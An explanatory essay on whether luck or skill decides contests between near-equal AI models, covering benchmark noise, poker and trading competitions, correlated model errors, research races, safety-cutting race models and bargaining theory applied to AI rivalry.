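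According to Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Epoch's new statistical method gives better-justified error estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The ranges in Epoch's September data are narrower than those in the data behind the table. The 90% range for OpenAI's o3, for example, is 145.3 to 148.5, compared with 144.4 to 153.0. If the newest models have errors the size of o3's in the September data, and the errors are independent, two models need to be about 2.3 points apart before their order is reasonably certain. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra is large enough, but GPT-6 Astra's original two-point lead over Fable 5.1 is not, and neither are the leads in four of the table's six changes of leader.

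A single number also hides differences that could decide a particular contest. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks but scored only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on the paper's own benchmark of 206 tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but did badly at software engineering. Two models with similar index scores can therefore perform very differently in a programming contest. Chess players with equal ratings seldom differ in this way, because their ratings are based only on chess.

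### Will the gaps close?

Hans Gundlach and two colleagues at MIT think that AI models will converge. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who spends ever more on training with one who never spends more than $1,000. They measure both by their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and use a published formula for how loss falls with computing power:

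loss = 1.7 + 1070 × compute^(−0.155)

No amount of computing gets below 1.7. Ten times as much computing removes about 30% of whatever loss remains above that.

Both developers benefit from progress they don't pay for. Each year, chips deliver 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms make each unit of computing 2.8 times as effective, so even the $1,000 developer's effective computing power grows 3.9-fold a year. The bigger-spending developer also raises its budget 3.6-fold a year, so its effective computing power grows 14-fold. With these figures, the formula gives the following results.

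| Years | Big spender's budget | Loss above 1.7, $1,000 developer | Loss above 1.7, big spender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap peaks after about three years and then closes, although the difference in spending keeps growing, because the big spender nears the limit first and has little left to gain while the other developer is still improving. No developer could spend the $113 trillion in the last row, which is about what the whole world produces in a year, but if the big spender ran out of money, the other developer would catch up sooner.

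Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence from real models. On a test called MMLU-Pro, the best models that are cheap to run have caught up quickly with the best models overall. But when the researchers compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap looked constant or growing. They also make an exception for contests, where a rival trying to win will look for situations its opponent has never met, and a tiny difference in ability can decide a race.

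A year later, three of the same researchers and two others found that whether the gap between the two developers closes depends on the measure (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Two AI Metrics Diverged*). They consider any measure that improves smoothly with computing power and never gets worse. If the measure has an upper bound, as a percentage score does, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no upper bound, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log(log(compute)), which is itself extremely slow.

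The growth rates above explain the double logarithm. After t years, the logarithm of computing power has grown by 2.64t for the big spender and 1.37t for the other developer, so the gap widens every year on a measure that follows log(compute). Taking the logarithm again turns the ratio of 2.64 to 1.37 into a constant difference of about 0.66. The gap therefore stays fixed on a measure that grows like log(log(compute)) and closes on one that grows more slowly.

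The same ability can be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. Suppose a task has many steps that must all go right, and a model has a small chance of error at each. Its ability can be measured by how often it completes a 100-step task, which cannot exceed 100%, or by how long a task it can complete half of the time, which has no limit.

| | Errors per step | Success on a 100-step task | Steps it can complete half of the time |
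|---|---|---|---|
| Leader now | 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 693 |
| Follower now | 1 in 500 | 81.9% | 346 |
| Leader later | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 69,000 |
| Follower later | 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 6,900 |

The follower has nearly caught up on the first measure, from almost nine points behind to less than one, but on the second it has fallen from half of the leader's level to a tenth. Which measure matters depends on what people want done. Fogelson and colleagues imagine one programmer who checks an AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes, and another who wants to leave it alone for as long as possible. The first programmer will eventually find the two models much the same, while the second will always notice a clear difference.

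Apparent convergence on benchmarks is hard to interpret because most benchmarks give a percentage, so scores bunch together near the top even if the models differ in capability. The index avoids this by having no maximum. Fogelson and colleagues report that capability on such a scale rises in step with the logarithm of computing power, so gaps between models can persist or grow on the index.

Games show the same split. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so the weakest engines win about as often against people as the strongest do. When engines play each other, the results depend on the gap in their ratings. Studies that Fogelson and colleagues cite found that ratings in several board games rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, at least until play approaches perfection. Their framework leaves out contests in which only rank matters, such as a government contract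 for the best model. They point out that the bigger spender might win all of those, since it would always keep at least a tiny advantage. But that holds only if the contest has no noise, because in a noisy contest a competitor with a tiny advantage wins barely more than half of the time.

Both papers describe a rich developer and a poor one, which is a different situation from that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If two leaders keep increasing their spending and one always spends twice as much as the other, their losses will converge, but the gap in the logarithm of their computing power will stay the same. The theory gives no reason to expect the gap between them on the index to narrow or widen. It also assumes that improvements in algorithms reach everyone. A developer that kept its discoveries secret, including any made by its own AI, could slow convergence or delay it for a long time.

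### Poker with the luck taken out

In poker, a small gap between models is hard to measure. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests language models at two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to an equilibrium strategy. Each model played 5,000 hands. With the noise typical of the game, a model's result over that many hands would have a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), nearly three times what a strong professional usually wins.

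The benchmark therefore uses a technique called AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result was luck and subtracts it. Suppose two players have each put 100 big blinds into the pot with one card to come, and the first has an 80% chance of winning. She gains 60 on average (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100). If she wins 100, AIVAT counts 40 as good luck, and if she loses 100, it counts 160 as bad luck. Her adjusted result is 60 either way. Over many such hands the luck averages zero (0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 160), so subtracting it doesn't favour either player.

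AIVAT does this for every card dealt. Because the program's own strategy is known, AIVAT can also adjust for the program's random choices. When GTO Wizard AI chooses at random between calling and folding, AIVAT can compare the choice it made with the average of the choices it might have made. AIVAT also averages over all the hands with which the program might have played the same way, instead of counting only the hand it held. Together these adjustments cut the standard deviation to a third, which gives the same precision as playing about ten times as many hands.

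The table shows the adjustments in bb/100. Subtracting the two luck columns from the second column gives the adjusted score, apart from small discrepancies.

| Model | Chips won | Averaged over the program's hands | Luck in the cards | Luck in the program's actions | Adjusted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 (extra high reasoning) | −26.3 | −26.0 | −11.4 | 1.4 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
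| GPT-5.4 (extra high reasoning) | 29.1 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 13.8 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 (high reasoning) | −22.2 | −26.2 | −1.5 | −6.7 | −18.2 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 18.8 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −18.1 | 6.4 | −2.3 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −31.1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −148.2 | −13.3 | 1.2 | −136.2 | 13.1 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 comfortably beat a superhuman program when measured by chips alone. After the adjustment, both lose to it by a wide margin, and GPT-5.3, which lost chips, scores slightly better than either of them.

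The improvement over time is far too large to be luck. OpenAI's best result rose from −136.2 for GPT-4 to −16 for GPT-5.3 in two years and nine months. GPT-4 did worse than a player who folds every hand, who would score about −65.

The top five models are only 6.2 bb/100 apart, and the difference between the first and the fifth has a standard deviation of 6.0. Applying the variance equation to these results shows the paradox of skill. Across all 15 language models tested, noise accounts for about 2% of the variance. Among the top five, the scores vary less than noise alone would usually produce, so there is no sign of any difference in skill. Choosing the five by their scores narrows the range somewhat, and their skill could still differ by a few bb/100 without this test detecting it.

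More hands would help separate the models. If the gap of 1.8 bb/100 between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 is real, it would take about 142,000 hands from each model before the expected difference reached two standard deviations. At the original runs' cost per hand, that would come to about $84,000, and the models' maker will soon replace both of them.

### Contests that keep the luck

Public contests seldom make such adjustments. In October 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em against each other in PokerBattle, with a big blind of $20. After 3,799 hands, OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of about $36,700, roughly $3,000 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

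If luck has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands, its standard deviation over 3,799 hands is about 616 big blinds (100 × √37.99), or $12,300, for each player. Nine equally good players would typically finish with about $6,800 between first and second, more than twice the actual gap, so we can't tell from this event whether o3 plays better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. But bad luck can't explain why Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole $100,000 stake, a loss of about eight standard deviations.

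Trading contests are even noisier. In the first round of Alpha Arena, in the autumn of 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of 22%, and GPT-5 came last with a loss of 63%.

Luck alone could have produced the gap of 85 percentage points, because the models could borrow to make larger bets. If the coins' prices moved by about 3% on a typical day, six equally skilled traders with positions twice the size of their accounts would typically finish about 63 points apart from first to last. With positions five times the size, they would finish about 157 points apart. This calculation is rough, since an account cannot fall below zero and models that bet the same way share the same luck. Lack of skill may explain some of the losses, because a model that trades too often pays fees every time,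 but the final ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. A version of xAI's Grok that was not yet on sale won a later round, but that round was in American shares, so the result doesn't make the ranking any clearer.

The formula for detecting a fund manager's edge also gives the time such a contest would need. With daily swings of 3%, the yearly noise is about 57%, so a model that gained an extra 50% a year would need about five years to show that the gain wasn't luck. A new model takes the record on Epoch's index within weeks, so the one being tested would be obsolete long before the contest could establish its skill at trading.

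The University of Hong Kong's July 2026 study of AI currency trading has the same problem in a calmer market. If a currency moves by about half a percent a day, its yearly noise is about 8%, and a trader with an edge of 2% a year would need more than sixty years to pass the test. Trading with borrowed money does not shorten that time, because it multiplies the edge and the noise equally. Testing models on old prices provides more years of data, but their training data may cover those years. A currency study of ordinary length can detect little besides a very large edge or a very bad trader.

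Forecasting contests separate skill from luck better because the competitors answer the same questions. An unlikely event hurts the scores of everyone who called it unlikely, so most of that bad luck cancels out when the scores are compared. The forecasting site Metaculus compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), reports that the professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. A year earlier they had led by 20 points.

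Metaculus's scores use the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On that scale, a lead of 20 points is like giving the actual outcome 61% when the opponent gives it 50%, and a lead of 0.26 is like giving it 50.1%. If the difference between the teams' scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 40 points, a true gap of 20 points would show after about 16 questions, while a gap of 0.26 would need about 95,000. The comparison could therefore detect a change as large as the bots catching up, but not which team is now better. It also compares two averages of ten, so it doesn't rank individual bots.

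Short contests like these can separate good models from poor ones and this year's models from last year's, but they are unreliable for ranking the best few, which their league tables seem to do. More hands, more questions or a correction like AIVAT's would reduce the error, so this luck comes from the measurement. A ranking that changes from one contest to the next therefore does not mean that the leading models have run out of room to improve.

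In poker, the leading models clearly have not reached the limit of skill. The five that the benchmark cannot separate all lose between 16 and 22 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, which is itself only close to perfect. They lose partly because of basic errors, such as GPT-5.3 misreading the suits of about 2% of its hands. Even a perfect score would leave some mistakes undetected, because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents and so never exploits predictable play. In office work, Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. If the leading models are close, it is more likely because their developers use similar methods, data and chips than because the models have all reached the same limit.

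## Would luck decide between near-equal advanced AI rivals?

Suppose two developers, or two countries, each have an AI system far more capable than today's, and compete for markets, discoveries or military advantage. The paradox of skill suggests that luck would decide who wins, but the argument needs four premises:

1. The rivals are close in skill.
2. The contest contains a lot of noise that neither side can remove.
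3. Few contests count, so the noise doesn't average out.
4. Nothing else separates the rivals, such as computing power or a head start.

No study seems to have tested the whole argument. The models of shared errors, racing and bargaining below come from published work, but applying them to advanced AI is inference, as are most of the worked examples.

The first premise roughly fits today's leading models, which replace each other at the top of Epoch's index within weeks. Whether it will fit more advanced systems depends mainly on whether leads grow or shrink over time.

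Whether the second premise holds depends on the field, since share prices are very noisy and checking a proof involves almost no noise. It probably holds for war and poker. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who say that good moves in both reliably improve the chance of success, although much uncertainty remains. The same paper describes a forecasting tournament in which the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others did 100 days ahead, so some of what looked like noise to most forecasters was predictable. But if two AI rivals could both see that far ahead, neither would gain an advantage from it, and anything they still couldn't predict would be luck for both.

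### Many small decisions or one large one

The third premise fails if a contest consists of many small, independent decisions. Suppose the better rival wins 51% of decisions, each worth one point. Over 10,000 decisions its expected lead is 200 points, with a standard deviation of 100, so it finishes ahead about 98% of the time.

If the rivals also face one decision worth 1,000 points, and the better rival again has a 51% chance of winning it, whoever wins that decision will almost certainly finish ahead. The better rival's chance of finishing ahead therefore falls from 98% to 51%. The large decision cancels nearly all the benefit of averaging, even though it is worth only a tenth as much as all the others together.

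A long series of contests therefore favours the better side only if the stakes are spread fairly evenly across them. Two AI systems that trade against each other all year might meet that condition, but if two systems fight a war after years of minor disputes, the war matters far more than all the disputes before it.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Averaging also requires the decisions to be independent, and they probably aren't if copies of one model make them all. If the model misjudges a certain kind of situation, every copy is likely to misjudge it, even if a developer runs a million of them.

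Studies of different models show how much independence shared mistakes can remove. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

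effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For nine models this gives about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas the expected number would have been less than one if their mistakes were independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in a legal test. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

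The formula also applies to decisions in a contest. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proves that if agents' errors stay correlated, adding more agents never removes all the variance in their average. In the example of 10,000 equal decisions, a correlation of 0.01 would make them equivalent to 99 independent decisions. The better rival would then finish ahead about 58% of the time instead of 98%.

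These studies tested different models, and copies of one model presumably share more mistakes. But the studies also gave every model the same questions, and copies working on different tasks would fail together less often. Models also generate text partly at random, which makes some of the copies' mistakes independent.

If every copy of a model would repeat a mistake in the same situation, the mistake is a lack of skill, but luck affects whether the contest produces that situation. A model with a rare blind spot could beat its rival for years and then lose the one conflict in which the blind spot mattered.

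Luck matters less when rivals make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of that correlation arises only because surprising events make every sensible forecast wrong.

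When both rivals make the same mistake at the same time, it cancels out, like rain that slows two runners equally. If two rivals differ in skill by 5 points and the noise in each one's performance has a standard deviation of 10, the better one wins 64% of the time when their noise is independent, but 77% when the correlation between their noise is 0.77.

### A research race

Suppose two developers are searching for the same discovery, and each one's chance of finding it at any moment stays the same however long it has been looking. Their chances of being first are then proportional to their speeds, so a developer that works 10% faster than its rival wins 1.1/2.1 of the time, or about 52%.

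If the race has 100 such steps, which each developer must complete in order, the faster developer wins about 75% of the time. At any moment, the faster developer has a 52.4% chance of being the next to complete a step, so the race is equivalent to a best-of-199 match.

| Steps in the race | 1% faster | 10% faster | 50% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 51% | 58% | 81% |
| 100 | 53% | 75% | Over 99% |
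| 1,000 | 59% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Luck still has a large effect on the 100-step race. If the slower developer averages a week per step, the faster one finishes about nine weeks ahead on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is more than thirteen weeks.

The assumption that time already spent searching never brings a discovery closer makes research about as unpredictable as it could plausibly be. Much of building AI is engineering, which takes a more predictable amount of time. If the time for each step had a standard deviation of only 30% of its average, a 10% faster developer would win a one-step race about 59% of the time and a 100-step race about 99% of the time.

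Sharing results has the opposite effect. If each developer immediately learns of the other's discoveries, through publication or leaks, both start each step level, and only the last step decides who finishes first. The 10% faster developer then wins 52% of the time however many steps there are, because its small advantage can't build up as it would if both kept their results secret.

### Leads that grow and leads that shrink

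In those calculations, winning one step doesn't help a developer win the next. If leads compound, each win makes the next more likely, and identical rivals can end up far apart, like the equally good songs in Pólya's urn. Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, one for each of two equally good developers. Each time a ball is drawn at random, the developer with that colour has a success and gets another ball in the urn.

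Although the two developers are equally skilled, the one that wins the first draw has a two-thirds chance of winning the second and a 75% chance of staying ahead in the long run. Winning the first three draws raises that long-run chance to 94%.

The effect is weaker if each side starts with a lot. With one ball each, there is a 50% chance that one developer will eventually have at least three quarters of the successes. With three balls each the chance is 21%, and with ten balls each it is 2%. Large companies with established income, staff and computing power are more like the urn with ten balls each. But a discovery that doubled the speed of research would be like adding ten balls at once.

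A small difference in skill does little to correct early luck in such a contest. If each red ball were 10% more likely to be drawn than each blue one, red would eventually dominate, but the ratio of red to blue would double only after the number of successes had grown about a thousandfold.

AI research could compound in this way because a good model can help build the next one. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the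 current acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. If that is true, withholding the evidence slows their efforts to catch up.

Acceleration at one company does not prove that its lead is compounding, because its rivals also use AI in their research. Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart. If progress speeds up for both, the second is still three months behind, but more progress happens in those three months. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the gap is 3.5 points, and at 28 points a year it is 7. For the delay to grow, the leader must have something the follower lacks, such as a stronger model that it uses only internally.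 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies do have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones.

Followers also catch up, as OpenAI did with Anthropic's record on Epoch's index. Nor has the early leader had the fastest growth in revenue, which pays for computing power. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. At those rates, a company with a tenth of its rival's revenue would overtake it in a little over two years. An early lead gives little protection if a follower's gains compound faster than the leader's, as they can.

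The outcome depends on whether the leader's advantage compounds faster than its rivals catch up. If a developer is one month ahead and its lead grows by 10% a month, it will be almost ten months ahead after two years. If the lead shrinks by 10% a month, it will be only two or three days ahead. METR's findings make a growing lead plausible, but there is little public sign of one so far, since the top position has changed hands often.

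### Unequal computing power

Even if two models are equally good, one side may have more computers to run its model on. That side can try more approaches to a problem, test more designs and run more copies at once. It would have the same advantage if the contest were repeated, so the result would be predictable even though neither model is better.

Economists often describe contests of this kind with a model named after Gordon Tullock:

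P(A wins) = Aᵐ / (Aᵐ + Bᵐ)

A and B are the resources the two sides commit, and m measures how strongly resources affect the result. At m = 0 the contest is a coin toss. As m rises, the side with more resources becomes more likely to win.

| m | 10% more resources | Twice the resources | Ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
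| 5 | 62% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The one-step research race is the case m = 1 if speed is proportional to resources. Adding steps has the same effect as raising m. A developer that works twice as fast as its rival wins a ten-step race about 94% of the time, which corresponds to an m of nearly 4.

Extra computing power does not always increase speed proportionally, because a hundred copies may repeat one another's work and some experiments have to wait for earlier results. It may also be useless at the decisive moment. A poker player who already follows a perfect strategy, for example, gains nothing from a faster computer. There seems to be no good estimate of m for contests between AI systems, but a tenfold advantage in resources would make a close result unlikely unless m were very low.

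Rivals choose how many resources to commit. Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth $100 billion to each, with m = 1. If each spends $25 billion, neither can do better by spending more or less. Each then has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of $25 billion. If they had agreed to spend nothing and share the prize equally, each would have gained $50 billion.

### Favourites, underdogs and risk

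Rivals can also change how much luck a contest contains. Mauboussin advises underdogs to complicate the game, and he told Knowledge at Wharton that favourites should simplify it. More noise lowers the favourite's chance of winning. Under the formula for two rivals, with a skill gap of 5, raising the noise on each side from 10 to 30 cuts that chance from 64% to 55%.

The underdog has more control over the total noise, because the favourite cannot remove what the underdog adds. Suppose the favourite plays very safely and cuts its noise from 10 to 2, while the underdog gambles and doubles its noise from 10 to 20. The variances add up, so the total noise still rises, and the favourite's chance of winning falls from 64% to 60%.

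An underdog can gain from gambling even if the gamble slightly lowers its average performance. If doubling the noise in its performance also lowers its average by 2 points, its chance of winning still rises from 36% to 38%. But extra noise alone cannot raise an underdog's chance above one half when good and bad surprises are equally likely. To become the favourite, it needs more skill, more resources or a different contest.

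Near-equal rivals gain little at the start from choosing a riskier or safer strategy, but the incentive grows once one of them falls behind. A developer that expects to lose a conventional race might bet everything on an untested design, while the leader might prefer slow, reliable improvements. A small initial difference could therefore lead to very different strategies.

### When safety costs speed

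One way to gamble is to neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. At 0 they don't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

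If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead here is the gap in capability between the leader and the second team.

For example, suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the second team could win with a level just below 0.2 and have almost a 20% chance of avoiding disaster. At a level of 0.1, the leader is secure, because the second team would have to abandon safety completely to win. But the leader's AI then has a 90% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 50%.

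In this version of the model, the most capable team always wins, so luck does not affect who comes first. But when the race is close, the winner's AI is less likely to be safe, so what happens afterwards depends more on chance.

The table gives the overall chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

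| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Teams behave most safely when they know least about how their capabilities compare. A small cut in safety can decide the race when two teams know they are close, but is unlikely to when their capabilities could be far apart. If the same reasoning applies to other kinds of uncertainty, a race that competitors expect luck to decide could be safer than a close race in which they know precisely where they stand.

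The model is greatly simplified. It assumes that teams always gain speed at a fixed rate by giving up safety, that only the first AI matters, and that teams cannot make enforceable agreements. Today's developers are closer to the last column because of public benchmarks, although they keep some of their strongest models secret.

### Bargaining instead of competing

Rivals who expect luck to decide a costly contest have a reason to avoid it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes war as a costly lottery. In his example, two states can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (0.5 × $100 − $20), so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

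The states do not have to be equal for a deal to be possible. If one had an 80% chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to it and nothing to the other. The stronger state would prefer any share above $60 to fighting, and the weaker one would accept any share above zero. The costs of fighting create room for a deal, and the odds determine who gets more of the prize. Rivals who dislike risk have even more room, because they would prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

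More randomness can also make war less attractive. Fearon notes that some military technologies make both total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival may then be less willing to fight.

Fearon asks why rivals sometimes fight anyway, and he gives two main answers. One is **private information**. If each state believes it is certain to win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each can gain by exaggerating its strength, and explaining how it plans to win might help the other stop it.

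*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this problem could be serious for AI. Satellites can show how large a country's data centres are but not which algorithms they run, so near-equal rivals could both believe that they were ahead. Spies might provide better information.

Fearon's other main answer is a **commitment problem**, in which both sides would like a deal but at least one would have a reason to break it. A large advantage from striking first can cause this. Suppose whoever attacks first in his example wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either state ($75 − $20), so each needs at least $55 to keep the peace. Together they need $110, which is more than there is to share. If the attacker won only 60% of the time, each would need $40, and a stable deal would be possible.

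A change in strength over time can have the same effect. Suppose two rivals are equal today, but one will have a 90% chance of winning a fight next year. Fighting now is worth $30 to the declining side. The rising side could promise to pay it $40 next year, but could then safely refuse, because fighting would cost the declining side more than it could expect to win. The declining side may therefore fight now, while it still has an even chance.

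The LessWrong essay describes this as the more serious danger with AI. According to the essay, a country that developed superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive advantage over all others, and nobody could then hold it to its earlier promises. The essay suggests that reliable lie detection might help, as might AI systems that refuse to help their own country disempower others, but it does not claim that either would be easy to achieve.

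Fearon is less convinced by a third obstacle, prizes that cannot be divided. Rivals can usually compensate the loser or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did to allocate construction contracts. A lottery would give near-equal rivals about the same chances as a fight, without the damage. But it works only if the loser accepts the result, so it also requires commitment.

In Fearon's account, better information about rivals' strength makes agreement easier, but in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, it leads to more dangerous behaviour. The results differ because the teams in the race model cannot agree to slow down. Publishing capabilities is therefore more likely to help if rivals can also make and enforce an agreement.

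### What would decide the result

If the rivals do compete, the deciding factor depends on the conditions of the contest.

| Deciding factor | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | The gap in skill is small compared with the noise, one or a few events carry most of the stakes, and resources are similar | Two equal developers search for one unpredictable discovery |
| A slight edge in skill | There are many independent decisions of similar importance | Two systems make thousands of unrelated trades |
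| Resources | One side has much more computing power, and the contest rewards it | One developer can run ten times as many experiments |
| An early lead | Each gain makes the next one easier, and rivals cannot catch up as fast | A better secret model speeds up work on its successor |
| Stalemate | Each side can stop the other from winning, and neither makes a serious mistake | Both sides can defend their networks against any attack |

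The same contest can fit more than one row at different times. In Pólya's urn, luck determines the leader during the first few draws, and compounding then preserves the lead. Someone who began watching at the hundredth draw would see the stronger side usually win, with little sign that the two had started equal.
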